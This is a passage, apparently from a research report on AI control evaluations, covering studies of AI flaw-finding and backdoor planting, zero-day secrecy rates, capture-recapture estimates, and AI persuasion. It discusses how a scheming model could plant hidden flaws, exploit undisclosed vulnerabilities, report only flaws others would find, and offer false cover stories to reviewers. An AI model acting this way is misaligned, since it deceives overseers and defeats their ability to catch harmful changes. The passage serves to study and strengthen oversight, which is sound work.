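The AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defense research agency DARPA held from 2023 to 2025, was a much larger test. Seven systems reached the final, where they worked without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source software. The organizers had planted 63 flaws in it, most of them handmade and modeled on past flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), at an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at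 70, so some earlier accounts report lower percentages.

These figures pool the results of all seven systems, and no single system did as well. The winning team's report, *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), reports that its system found 43 flaws, or 68% of the corrected total of 63. A company that used only the winning system as its monitor would have missed 20 flaws, compared with nine if it had used all seven.

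To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to submit a witness, in this case an input that made the program crash, hang or set off an automatic detector. This made the scoring objective, but it also restricted the contest to flaws that such an input can reveal. A contest like this would usually exclude a flaw that only makes a program return a slightly wrong answer, although an attacker might want exactly that kind of flaw.

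The planted flaws were also easier to find than the headline figure suggests. Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 with fuzzing alone, a standard technique that feeds a program huge numbers of automatically varied inputs until one makes it fail. The organizers had deliberately made some flaws easy to find, to test how well the systems could repair them. Six of the seven systems did find flaws that fuzzing missed, which Zhang and colleagues credit largely to the systems' language models. Many of the remaining failures had little to do with skill. Several systems stopped working partway through, in at least one case because a server ran out of memory, so the scores probably understate what the same methods could have achieved.

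An attacker might not choose flaws the way the organizers did. Nine of the 63 flaws escaped all seven systems. Some required long chains of exact calculation, and others exposed limits in the testing tools. An attacker who could predict which flaws would escape would plant only flaws like those nine, and the systems would catch far fewer than 86%.

Results from early 2026 suggest that even strong models were unreliable on harder material. In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) asked models to find backdoors, which are planted flaws that give their author secret access. The models worked from compiled programs, the form that a computer runs, without the source code that programmers write. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded on 49% of the tasks. Reviewers at an AI company would normally have the source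 code, which should make their job easier. A later ranking of 26 models in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* places Opus 4.6 second at detection, so at least one model has since done better.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested three models on research code with planted flaws. The best model gave a flawed codebase a higher suspicion score than a clean one about 77% of the time and located the flaw on its first guess 42% of the time. Newer models have overtaken those used in this test and in the one with compiled programs, so today's best AI reviewers would probably score higher. Today's best models are probably also better at planting flaws, and a control evaluation depends on how the two abilities compare.

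A high detection score can also hide a weakness. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) distinguishes between blocking a harmful change and identifying the flaw that makes it harmful. A model might reject a change because the code looks untidy, and a test that counts only rejections would record a success, but the model may miss the next attack if the code is tidier. The paper also points out that benchmarks use flaws already known to the evaluators, while reviewers in real projects don't know what they are looking for. Its system, PRGuard, found twelve undisclosed vulnerabilities in five real software projects and could demonstrate each one. This is good evidence that it can find real flaws, but nobody knows how many others it missed.

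### Two real cases

In experiments with planted flaws, the organizers reveal the answer at the end, but in real cases outsiders have to work out what happened and may never be certain. The evidence can differ widely between cases, as it did for Dual_EC_DRBG and XZ Utils.

Dual_EC_DRBG is a random number generator that the US standards agency, NIST, published in 2006. Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders can't predict. The generator used two fixed constants, *P* and *Q*, which are points on a mathematical curve, and the standard did not adequately explain how its authors had chosen them. In 2007, the Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out that there had to be a number *e* for which

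*P* = *eQ*

and that anyone who knew *e* could predict the generator's future output after seeing a small sample. They confirmed this by choosing constants of their own, for which they knew the secret number.

They could prove that a backdoor was possible but not that anybody knew *e* for the published constants, and they said explicitly that they were not accusing NIST of planting one. The number *e* would have been conclusive evidence, since anyone could check a proposed value with one multiplication, but calculating it from *P* and *Q* was far beyond any practical method of the time. Someone who had picked the constants with *e* in mind could have kept it and had no need to calculate it.

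The strongest evidence of intent came from outside the code. In 2013, newspapers reported on leaked documents from the National Security Agency, the US intelligence agency that had helped write the standard, and these pointed to a deliberate backdoor. NIST then advised against using the generator and later withdrew it. In the six years between Shumow and Ferguson's warning and the newspaper reports, experts understood the weakness well but could not establish whether it was planted.

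The other case is a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of data compression tools found on most Linux systems. In March 2024, Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should and using too much processing power. He investigated and found the backdoor in the two latest releases. It would have allowed the holder of a particular secret key to run commands on affected machines. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had added it after contributing to the project for more than two years and becoming one of its maintainers.

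Once Freund knew where to look, he and others could show within days that the code was malicious, because what it did had no innocent explanation. The backdoor gave its planter a large advantage and passed review, but it slightly changed how the software worked. Freund was not reviewing XZ Utils when he noticed the delay. Without that delay, the backdoor might have spread from test versions of Linux to a great many servers.

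Neither case provides much evidence about how often planted flaws are discovered. People know about XZ Utils because the planter made a mistake, and no one would know about a planter who made none. A superhuman planter would presumably make fewer mistakes of this kind, so evaluators can't count on unexplained delays to detect successful attacks.

### Planting and finding are different skills

Tests in which humans insert the flaws measure how well safeguards detect flaws that humans can produce. If reviewers miss many flaws inserted by ordinary contractors, they will probably miss at least as many from a more skilled attacker. A high detection rate, however, holds only for attackers of about the same skill as the contractors.

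The Elo formula from chess gives a rough idea of how quickly a good result could lose its value. If each planted flaw is a game that the reviewers win by finding it, the seven systems in the AI Cyber Challenge together won 54 of 63 games, which corresponds to a lead of about 311 points over the people who planted the flaws. Against a planter rated 400 points higher than those people, the same systems would find about 38% of the flaws, and against one rated 800 points higher, about 6%. Planting and finding flaws may not follow the Elo formula, and nobody has established whether the best AI planters are ahead of the best humans, or by how much. Games in which one AI model plants backdoors for another to find are a first step toward answering these questions.

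The human planters in these experiments may not represent the best that humans can do, because few of them had to meet all three demands that a real attacker faces. Braz and colleagues deliberately chose common flaws that they could expect a reviewer to recognize. The contractors who tested CriticGPT tried to be subtle, but their bugs did not have to be useful to them. The organizers of the AI Cyber Challenge wanted the systems to find many of their flaws. None of the experiments gave a planter nearly as much time or motivation as Jia Tan had, who spent more than two years on a single backdoor.

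A system's skill at finding flaws is an imperfect guide to its skill at planting them, although there is far more evidence about finding. The two skills overlap, since both require a detailed understanding of how programs go wrong, and a planter who is good at finding flaws can judge whether a new one would work. But a finder can look for any flaw anywhere in a program and can often confirm it with an input that triggers it. A planter has to produce a particular advantage in a particular program without breaking it, and has to predict what somebody else will overlook, which an excellent finder could be bad at.

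AI training may widen the difference between models' skill at finding flaws and their skill at planting them. A crash immediately and reliably shows that a model has found a flaw, so developers can give models a lot of practice at finding them. It is harder to score whether a planted flaw would get past a good reviewer, and developers have little commercial reason to train models to plant flaws. This suggests that models may have become superhuman at finding flaws before becoming superhuman at planting them, though the argument rests on incentives, not measurements. Models might still learn to plant flaws as a side effect of learning to write and review code.

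There is little direct evidence on how well AI models insert subtle flaws into code. oracore.dev's *ASMR-Bench Tests Sabotage Detection in ML Code* reports that flaws planted by AI models in research code were weaker than those planted by humans, although some still escaped the auditors. If that result is right, those models were not yet superhuman at planting flaws, at a time when models had already outperformed paid reviewers at finding bugs. But the result came from early-2026 models and may also reflect how much effort the researchers put into elicitation.

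In the CriticGPT study, the people who inserted bugs and the people who reviewed the code came from the same pool of contractors, so their general skill was presumably similar, yet the reviewers still missed many of the bugs. The inserted bugs were also harder for people to catch than naturally occurring ones, though this comparison is somewhat unfair because a person had already caught each of the natural bugs once. Even so, the study suggests that someone inserting flaws may not need to be more skilled than the reviewers to get flaws past them.

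To learn how good a system is at planting flaws, evaluators will therefore have to test planting itself. They could ask the system and a group of human experts to plant flaws in the same programs, with the same goals and plenty of time, and compare how often the same reviewers miss the flaws from each. Each planter would have to supply a witness for every flaw, so that nobody gets credit for a flaw that does not work. Even if the system tried its best, a poor score would not show that it is harmless, because a system that is bad at planting flaws but very good at finding them can use the ones that human programmers left in the code by accident.

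## Knowing software flaws that have not been disclosed

An attacker has to know about an accidental software flaw to use it. A red team may be as good as the AI system at finding flaws and still not know of a zero-day that the system has found.

Suppose a program has exactly one flaw that would let an attacker past the safeguards, and any expert team has a 20% chance of finding it in the time available. Suppose also that the AI system is no better than an expert team. If the system finds the flaw, an expert red team searching independently will still miss it 80% of the time.

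The red team doesn't need to find the same flaw as the attacker if others would work as well. If there are five usable flaws and the red team has a 20% chance of finding each, it finds none of them about 33% of the time. With 20 usable flaws, it finds none only about 1% of the time. The gap in knowledge therefore matters most for well-maintained software with few usable flaws left. Fixing flaws makes a successful attack less likely, but it also makes a red team's failure weaker evidence about an attacker who has found one of the remaining flaws.

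### Knowing one flaw and knowing a method

A secret flaw works only against the software that contains it and is useless once repaired, whereas a secret method of attack can produce new attacks on many targets. The best-known example of such a method comes from cryptography.

IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in the 1970s, and the US government adopted it in 1977. DES scrambles each block of a message in 16 rounds, using fixed tables of numbers. IBM published the tables but not its full reasons for choosing them, and some outsiders suspected a deliberate weakness.

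Around 1990, the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains encrypted versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the encrypted versions within each pair. An ideal encryption method would make all the resulting differences about equally common, but with a weaker one, some occur too often, and their frequencies reveal parts of the secret key.

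The method worked very well against several other ciphers, but it was impractical against full DES because it needed about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) chosen messages. Biham and Shamir also found that DES became much weaker if they replaced its tables with random ones. In 1994, Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, explained that the designers had known about the method by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. After discussions with the National Security Agency, they kept their reasons for choosing the tables secret, because explaining them would have revealed a powerful attack on other ciphers.

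IBM's designers therefore knew the method about 16 years before anyone published it. If a company had hired the best academic cryptographers in 1985 to attack a new cipher, they might well have failed even if the cipher had no defence against differential cryptanalysis. A second team of academics would probably have failed for the same reason. A single secret flaw differs mainly because each new red team has a fresh chance of finding it. When no team knows the method, their failures are not independent, and hiring more teams adds little evidence.

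### How long flaws stay secret

The best data on secret flaws come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. It covers more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private research group, from 2002 to 2016. The exploits and the flaws behind them lasted 6.9 years on average before becoming public. In a typical year, others found and disclosed about 5.7% of the group's stockpile.

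If that rate stayed constant, the chance that a flaw would remain secret for five years would be

(1 − 0.057)⁵ ≈ 0.75

or about 75%. This is probably too high. Ablon and Bogart also found that about a quarter of the exploits lasted less than a year and a half, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The average of 6.9 years comes from fitting an exponential curve, and on that curve the chance of lasting five years is e^(−5/6.9), or about 48%.

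How the researchers calculated the yearly rate may explain part of the difference. In a conference talk also called *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon described the 5.7% as a median over one-year intervals. Each interval's count included flaws the group had acquired during the year, so outsiders had less than a full year to find some of them.

A red team that starts looking when a three-month control evaluation begins shouldn't expect outsiders to reveal the undisclosed flaws the system knows before the evaluation ends. Both ways of counting support this. Ablon gives a 90-day rediscovery rate of 0.87%. Even if a quarter of flaws become public within a year and a half at a steady rate, only about 5% do so in any three months.

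Once the private group had found an exploitable flaw, it took a median of 22 days to develop a working exploit. A red team with similar skills could probably use a flaw within weeks of hearing about it, so the team mainly lacks the knowledge that the flaw exists.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND study measured how often flaws became public, so these figures don't directly measure how often two secretive groups find the same flaw. If a rival had found a flaw and kept quiet, the study would still have counted it as secret. The overlap between two private groups, which is what matters for a red team and an AI system, could therefore be larger than 5.7% a year.

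Studies of flaws that people report to software developers give higher rates. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that at least two independent parties had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. It was much lower for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, but that sample had only 57 flaws, two with duplicate reports.

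Herr and colleagues could count duplicate reports of a flaw only between the first report and the public announcement, since people have little reason to report a flaw again after it is announced. With more time, other people would have found more of these flaws independently. For Chrome and Android, over 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

The two studies also looked at different kinds of flaws. RAND's came from a group that developed exploits and kept them, while Herr and colleagues' came from people who wanted developers to fix the flaws and had often used widely available tools to find them. An AI system that knew several secret flaws would have good reason to save the one others were least likely to find, so the lower rediscovery rate is probably a better guide for that flaw.

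### The flaws that AI models found in 2026

AI models have made finding flaws much faster since those studies. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported in April that Anthropic's model had found thousands of serious flaws in about a month of testing. The researchers gave the model a program and a paragraph of instructions that essentially asked it to find a security flaw. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when they published the results, so Anthropic temporarily had private knowledge of a very large number of flaws.

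One of the flaws had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Another had existed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video library. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the relevant line of code five million times without catching the flaw.

The age of a flaw is weaker evidence of superhuman skill than it may seem, because some flaws will last for decades by chance, particularly if few people look in the right place. At a rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, about 20% of secret flaws would last 27 years. On the exponential curve with a mean of 6.9 years, about 2% would. The FFmpeg flaw is more impressive because people had tested the code heavily, although Carlini and colleagues thought it would be difficult to turn into a working exploit. Older flaws have turned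 up since. Calif's *$ cat bugs.txt*, a list of findings by a security company that uses AI to search for flaws, includes an exploit from October for a 37-year-old OpenBSD bug.

The number of flaws and the cost of finding them are stronger evidence. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The cost of searching matters for control because a deployed system may not start out knowing a useful flaw. Unless it learned of one in training or kept notes from earlier work, it would have to search for one using computing power that its developer controls.

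Whether Mythos Preview was superhuman depends on the comparison group. Anthropic said in April that models could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws, so a few people may still have been better. But even an expert can be far behind a model at finding a particular kind of flaw. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (2026) reports a talk in which Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, said that he had never found a remotely exploitable flaw of a certain type in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, until he used the company's programming agent and found several.

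Models' ability to exploit flaws improved even more suddenly than their ability to find them. Carlini and colleagues asked two models to write exploits for flaws in an older version of Firefox. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. A red team that relied on the older model would have seriously underestimated the newer one, even though Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws.

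OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in October 2026 was larger still. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the process. AI agents first selected the security-relevant code that ordinary users could reach, about 7% of the kernel. Other agents found 2,308 possible flaws there within 12 hours. A third set of agents reproduced 1,724 of these, and a fourth tried to write exploits that would give an ordinary user root access, or complete control of the machine. The run produced 1,169 working exploits based on 948 distinct flaws and cost about $1.2 million.

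OpenAI ran a similar search in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI*, that search produced 166 such exploits for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. In October, OpenAI spent about 2.4 times as much and got 5.7 times as many results, at about $1,280 per flaw. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new model, since OpenAI may also have improved the software around it.

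To compare these results with other people's, OpenAI also tested its system on an adapted version of Google's kernelCTF, a programme that pays for exploits against a hardened Linux kernel. The system produced 21 exploits in 112 hours. Help Net Security reports that the programme had accepted 26 from all its participants in 2026. Many of those participants presumably used AI too, so the system was probably faster even than people using AI tools.

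In a sample of 166 exploits from the search, OpenAI's researchers also identified ten exploitation techniques that were new to them and to the outside Linux experts they consulted. The sample is the same size as the July total, so the techniques may have come from GPT-5.6 Sol rather than the newer model. The techniques are closer to methods than to single flaws, because an attacker could reuse them on other flaws. But a few experts' unfamiliarity with a technique doesn't show that nobody knows it. Outside experts in 1985 would have called differential cryptanalysis new, although others already knew about it.

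Many of the 948 flaws did not stay private for long, and some were never private. When OpenAI finished its analysis after ten days, the Linux maintainers had patched 61 of them and had patches waiting for another 43. People were publicly reporting or discussing 299 more. Together, these 403 flaws make up 43% of the total. That share is much higher than the rediscovery rates from 2017, but it may overstate independent discovery, because OpenAI's own reports to the maintainers may account for some of the 403.

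A red team with only public information would not have known about the other 545 flaws, but it might not have needed them. Any of the 299 flaws still under discussion could have given it root access to a machine with the same kernel and no other protection. OpenAI warned that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on a machine without the latest patches should be treated as having root access. Evaluators can build that assumption into the test instead of asking the red team to find its own flaw. When software has few known flaws, they have less reason to assume that the red team and the system are equally well informed about it.

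OpenAI's checks also showed that it can be easier to tell that an attack worked than why. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 had used a different zero-day from the one the agent was supposed to exploit. An evaluation that only counted successful break-ins would have scored all 200 correctly but missed some of the flaws the system could use.

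### Two teams and the same flaws

In October 2026, urgent patches were released for two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. More than one team had used AI to find them within a short time, after years in which nobody had reported a way to exploit them.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's tools on July 30 and identified an exploitable flaw on August 11. OpenAI's researchers found it later the same day. According to UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, a researcher at Wiz, a Google-owned security company working separately, asked an AI agent in early August to test whether a weakness in one website program also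 affected another. Eight hours later, the agent reported that it didn't, but that it had found a problem in PHP. The researcher at first thought the model had made a mistake.

Accounts differ on who found which flaw when, but Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) confirms that Wiz found and reported both flaws independently. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026) reports that Calif and Wiz both used GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Wiz also used Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The discoveries may have coincided partly because both teams had recently gained access to the same model.

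This is good news for evaluators who use an AI model as a stand-in for the untrusted model, because if models of similar ability tend to find the same flaws, the stand-in may know many of the flaws that the untrusted model knows. But PHP2Shell is one case, and it became well known partly because several teams had found it. When only one model finds a flaw and nobody discloses it, the lack of overlap goes unreported. The case also doesn't show that a weaker trusted model would have found the flaws.

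PHP2Shell also shows that people can know about a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, had known about an underlying problem since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit it. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, a Wiz researcher said the problem had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". That may be an exaggeration, since Calif's work relied partly on human expertise. But a red team that had known about the problem in 2024 might reasonably have dismissed it. Evaluators who give a red team a list of known flaws should therefore include those that experts consider harmless.

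The AI searches have also made the older estimates of secrecy less reliable. Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) cites figures from large commercial and open-source software makers, whose combined total has risen within a few years from about two dozen critical flaws a month to about 600. If others now found half of all secret flaws each year, the chance of one staying secret for five years would fall from about 75% to about 3%. That would help red teams, but individual flaws can differ greatly from the average. The flaws that matter most for control are those only the most capable model can find, and other people's searches may hardly reduce how long those stay secret.

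### Estimating how many flaws remain

Evaluators can't count flaws that nobody has found, but they can estimate the number from the overlap between two searches. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, using a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then catch a second group and count how many are marked.

Suppose one search of a program finds 200 flaws, a second search finds 150, and 60 appear in both. The second search therefore found 60 of the first search's 200 flaws, or 30%. If it was equally likely to find any flaw in the program, its 150 flaws should also be about 30% of the total. The estimated total is

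*N* = (200 × 150) / 60 = 500

The two searches together found 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different flaws, so about 210 of the estimated 500 remain unseen. The standard formula for sampling error gives a 95% range of roughly 420 to 580 for the total.

That range is too narrow because it depends on the assumption that a flaw found by the first search was no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. In practice, some flaws are easier for everyone to find. These appear in both searches, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimated total.

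For example, the program might have 100 easy flaws and 2,400 hard ones. The first search finds 80% of the easy flaws and 5% of the hard ones. The second finds 70% of the easy flaws and one in 30 of the hard ones. If the two searches are independent for each flaw, the expected results are as follows:

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total in the program | 100 | 2,400 | 2,500 |
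| Found by the first search | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Found by the second search | 70 | 80 | 150 |
| Found by both | 56 | 4 | 60 |

The evaluators would see the same three numbers as before and estimate a total of 500 flaws. The real total would be 2,500, with 2,210 unseen instead of 210.

The general formula shows the direction of the error. Let *p* be the average chance that the first search finds a flaw, *q* the average chance for the second, and *c* the covariance between the two chances across flaws. The covariance is positive if flaws that are easier for one search also tend to be easier for the other. With large numbers of flaws, the estimate is approximately

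true total × *pq* / (*pq* + *c*)

In the example, *p* is 0.08, *q* is 0.06 and *c* is 0.0192, so the estimate is one fifth of the true total. If the two searches concentrated on different parts of the program, the covariance could be negative, which would make the estimate too high. Evaluators can't rely on that, because easy flaws and shared tools push the covariance up.

Flaws that neither search can find are a worse problem, because adding 10,000 of them to the program would leave all three counts unchanged. More searching by the same teams won't reveal these flaws if finding them takes a method that neither team knows. If both searches found exactly the same 50 flaws, the estimate of unseen flaws would be zero, but the results might match only because both teams used the same AI model.

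The estimate is therefore more useful as a warning than as an upper bound. If easy flaws are the main source of error, an estimate of 210 unseen flaws means there are probably at least that many, so the developer should not rely on the software being secure. A low estimate does much less to show that the software is secure, because the true number could be higher.

Evaluators could use the untrusted model for one of the two searches, which would at least compare its knowledge with the red team's. If the model knew of 200 flaws and the red team had found only 60 of them, the comparison would show that the red team was missing 140. But a scheming model could report only the flaws that other people were likely to find anyway. The overlap would then look large, and the estimated number of unseen flaws would be too low. Giving the red team a simulated secret flaw avoids this problem, because the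 evaluators don't need to know which real flaws the model has found.

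## Writing persuasive cover stories

An attack can succeed even after someone notices it, if the attacker can make it seem innocent. Suppose a reviewer asks an AI system why its code change removes a check on who may open a file. The system answers that another part of the program already makes the same check. If no such check exists and the change lets unauthorized people open the file, the answer is a cover story, an innocent explanation for a harmful action. The reviewer can look for the other check or take the system's word for it.

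Research on persuasion often runs together three abilities that matter differently here:

- **Changing opinions**, for example about tax policy, where there may be no correct answer.
- **Making a false technical claim plausible**, such as the claim that a program is safe. There is a ground truth, but the listener may have no reason for suspicion.
- **Explaining away evidence** that somebody has already found. The listener is suspicious, and the story has to fit facts that the attacker did not choose.

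A control evaluation mainly needs to put an upper bound on how well a model can explain away evidence, because a person usually asks what happened after a monitor raises a warning. It also needs to bound how well the model can make false claims plausible, since a reassuring description can stop a reviewer from looking closely. In both cases, the evaluation should measure how often reviewers approve harmful work that they would otherwise have rejected.

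Changing people's opinions matters less when they are reviewing a single piece of work. Dassanayake and colleagues describe a slower attack, in which a system gradually convinces a company's staff that its safety rules are excessive, but an evaluation that lasts a few weeks could hardly reproduce it. They also point out that a system can deceive people without making a false statement, by leaving out contrary evidence.

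### How well AI systems change opinions

The best measurements of persuasion concern opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In three of them, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with a human or an AI system for about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of humans moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

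| Human persuaders | Number of people | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The best individual in the first two experiments moved opinion by an estimated 9.9 points, four points less than the AI average.

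The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting listeners give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

In these results, the AI systems were superhuman at persuasion by text, at least compared with the people in the study. But their advantage seems to come from speed rather than better technique. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the systems' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a 95% range of −1.7 to 1.6. The number of factual claims the systems made per conversation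 also fell, from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups this number correlated closely with persuasiveness.

That is encouraging for human red teams, because they rarely have to explain a code change within seconds. A red team could spend days on 300 words, whereas the debaters could not type while they waited for a reply. But the experiments didn't test humans with that much time. The coached debaters also made 54% more factual claims than before without becoming significantly more persuasive.

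Listeners could barely tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, a less publicized result that is more worrying for cover stories. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The AI systems' effect faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the listeners whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. This fading offers a reviewer little protection, since a cover story only has to work until the reviewer approves the change.

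### Covert persuasion and warnings

AI systems seem much less persuasive in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, a ratio of about 11 rather than 21.

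Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) similarly argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not appeared in the real world. But a reviewer, unlike an ordinary user, has to read the explanation as part of the job, so the system has the reviewer's full attention, as in the open conversation. The system's purpose is also hidden, as in the covert condition. The 1-point result therefore shouldn't reassure anyone about cover stories.

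Reviewers have an advantage over most participants in these studies because their employer can warn them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a notice before the conversation that disclosed the chatbot's persuasive intent and its exact instructions. The notice reduced persuasion on all 60 policy issues, by at least an estimated two points on each, while a simpler label had little effect. Warnings during the conversation may help even more. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants who saw manipulative tactics flagged on screen as they occurred moved 3.3 points toward the chatbot's goal on a 100-point scale, while the others moved 15.3 points.

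Both warnings were more specific than any a company could give its reviewers. Participants learned either what the chatbot was trying to do or which messages to distrust. A reviewer would know only that the system might be hostile, and might have read hundreds of its honest explanations that week.

### False claims with a correct answer

Quizzes come closer to technical review because each question has a correct answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to two-option questions. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted with a human, who earned money for persuading them, or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

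When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 46% of the time if the persuader was the model and 35% if it was a human. Some of them would have been wrong anyway, so the gap of about 10 points is more informative than either figure. When the persuader argued for the right answer, the gap was only 3.5 points. Unlike the humans, the model became less persuasive during the quiz.

The quiz rules prohibited web searches, so participants could not check what they were told, and checking seems to matter a great deal. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. Instructing the models to use only accurate information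 also made them much worse at promoting conspiracies. A developer can't expect a hostile system to follow that instruction, but somebody else can check the system's claims before the reviewer relies on them.

### Training on human approval

An older experiment did let the judges check the answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training models to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers were concerned that a model might learn to seem right instead of being right. They trained small models on reading comprehension and programming, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training.

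The training made people approve more answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. For reading comprehension, 35 evaluators had three minutes per answer. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one training method and from 47% to 70% with another. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it and write their own tests. They accepted 30% of the wrong programs written before the training and 48% of those written after it, although they spent slightly longer on the later programs and tested them slightly more.

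Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with the training. In the reading task, the software had cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model, a second model that scored the answers during training, never saw the stories. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can improve its score only by making its answers more convincing.

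When Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing text and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading pattern disappeared. The pattern also disappeared when they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, although accuracy then stayed close to chance. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text. They repeated only one of the three training setups and none of the tests with human judges.

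Their criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading. It matters less for control evaluations, which assume that the system is trying to mislead. Whatever caused the models to write those programs, students who could run them still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. Ten students with ten minutes each are a poor guide to how professional reviewers would do, but the experiment shows that being able to run code is not enough, because the reviewer also has to choose a test that the flawed program fails.

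### How an explanation changes the odds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what a convincing explanation should do to a reviewer's suspicion. Let *H* mean that a change is hostile and *I* that it is innocent. Let *F* be a suspicious finding and *E* a convincing explanation of it. Then

P(*H* | *F*, *E*) / P(*I* | *F*, *E*) = [P(*H*) / P(*I*)] × [P(*F* | *H*) / P(*F* | *I*)] × [P(*E* | *H*, *F*) / P(*E* | *I*, *F*)]

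The left-hand side is the odds that the change is hostile. The right-hand side contains the odds before any evidence, the strength of the finding and the strength of the explanation.

Suppose a company reviews 10,100 changes, of which 100 are hostile. A certain suspicious finding turns up in half of the hostile changes and 0.5% of the innocent ones, or 50 of each. A change with this finding therefore has a 50% chance of being hostile.

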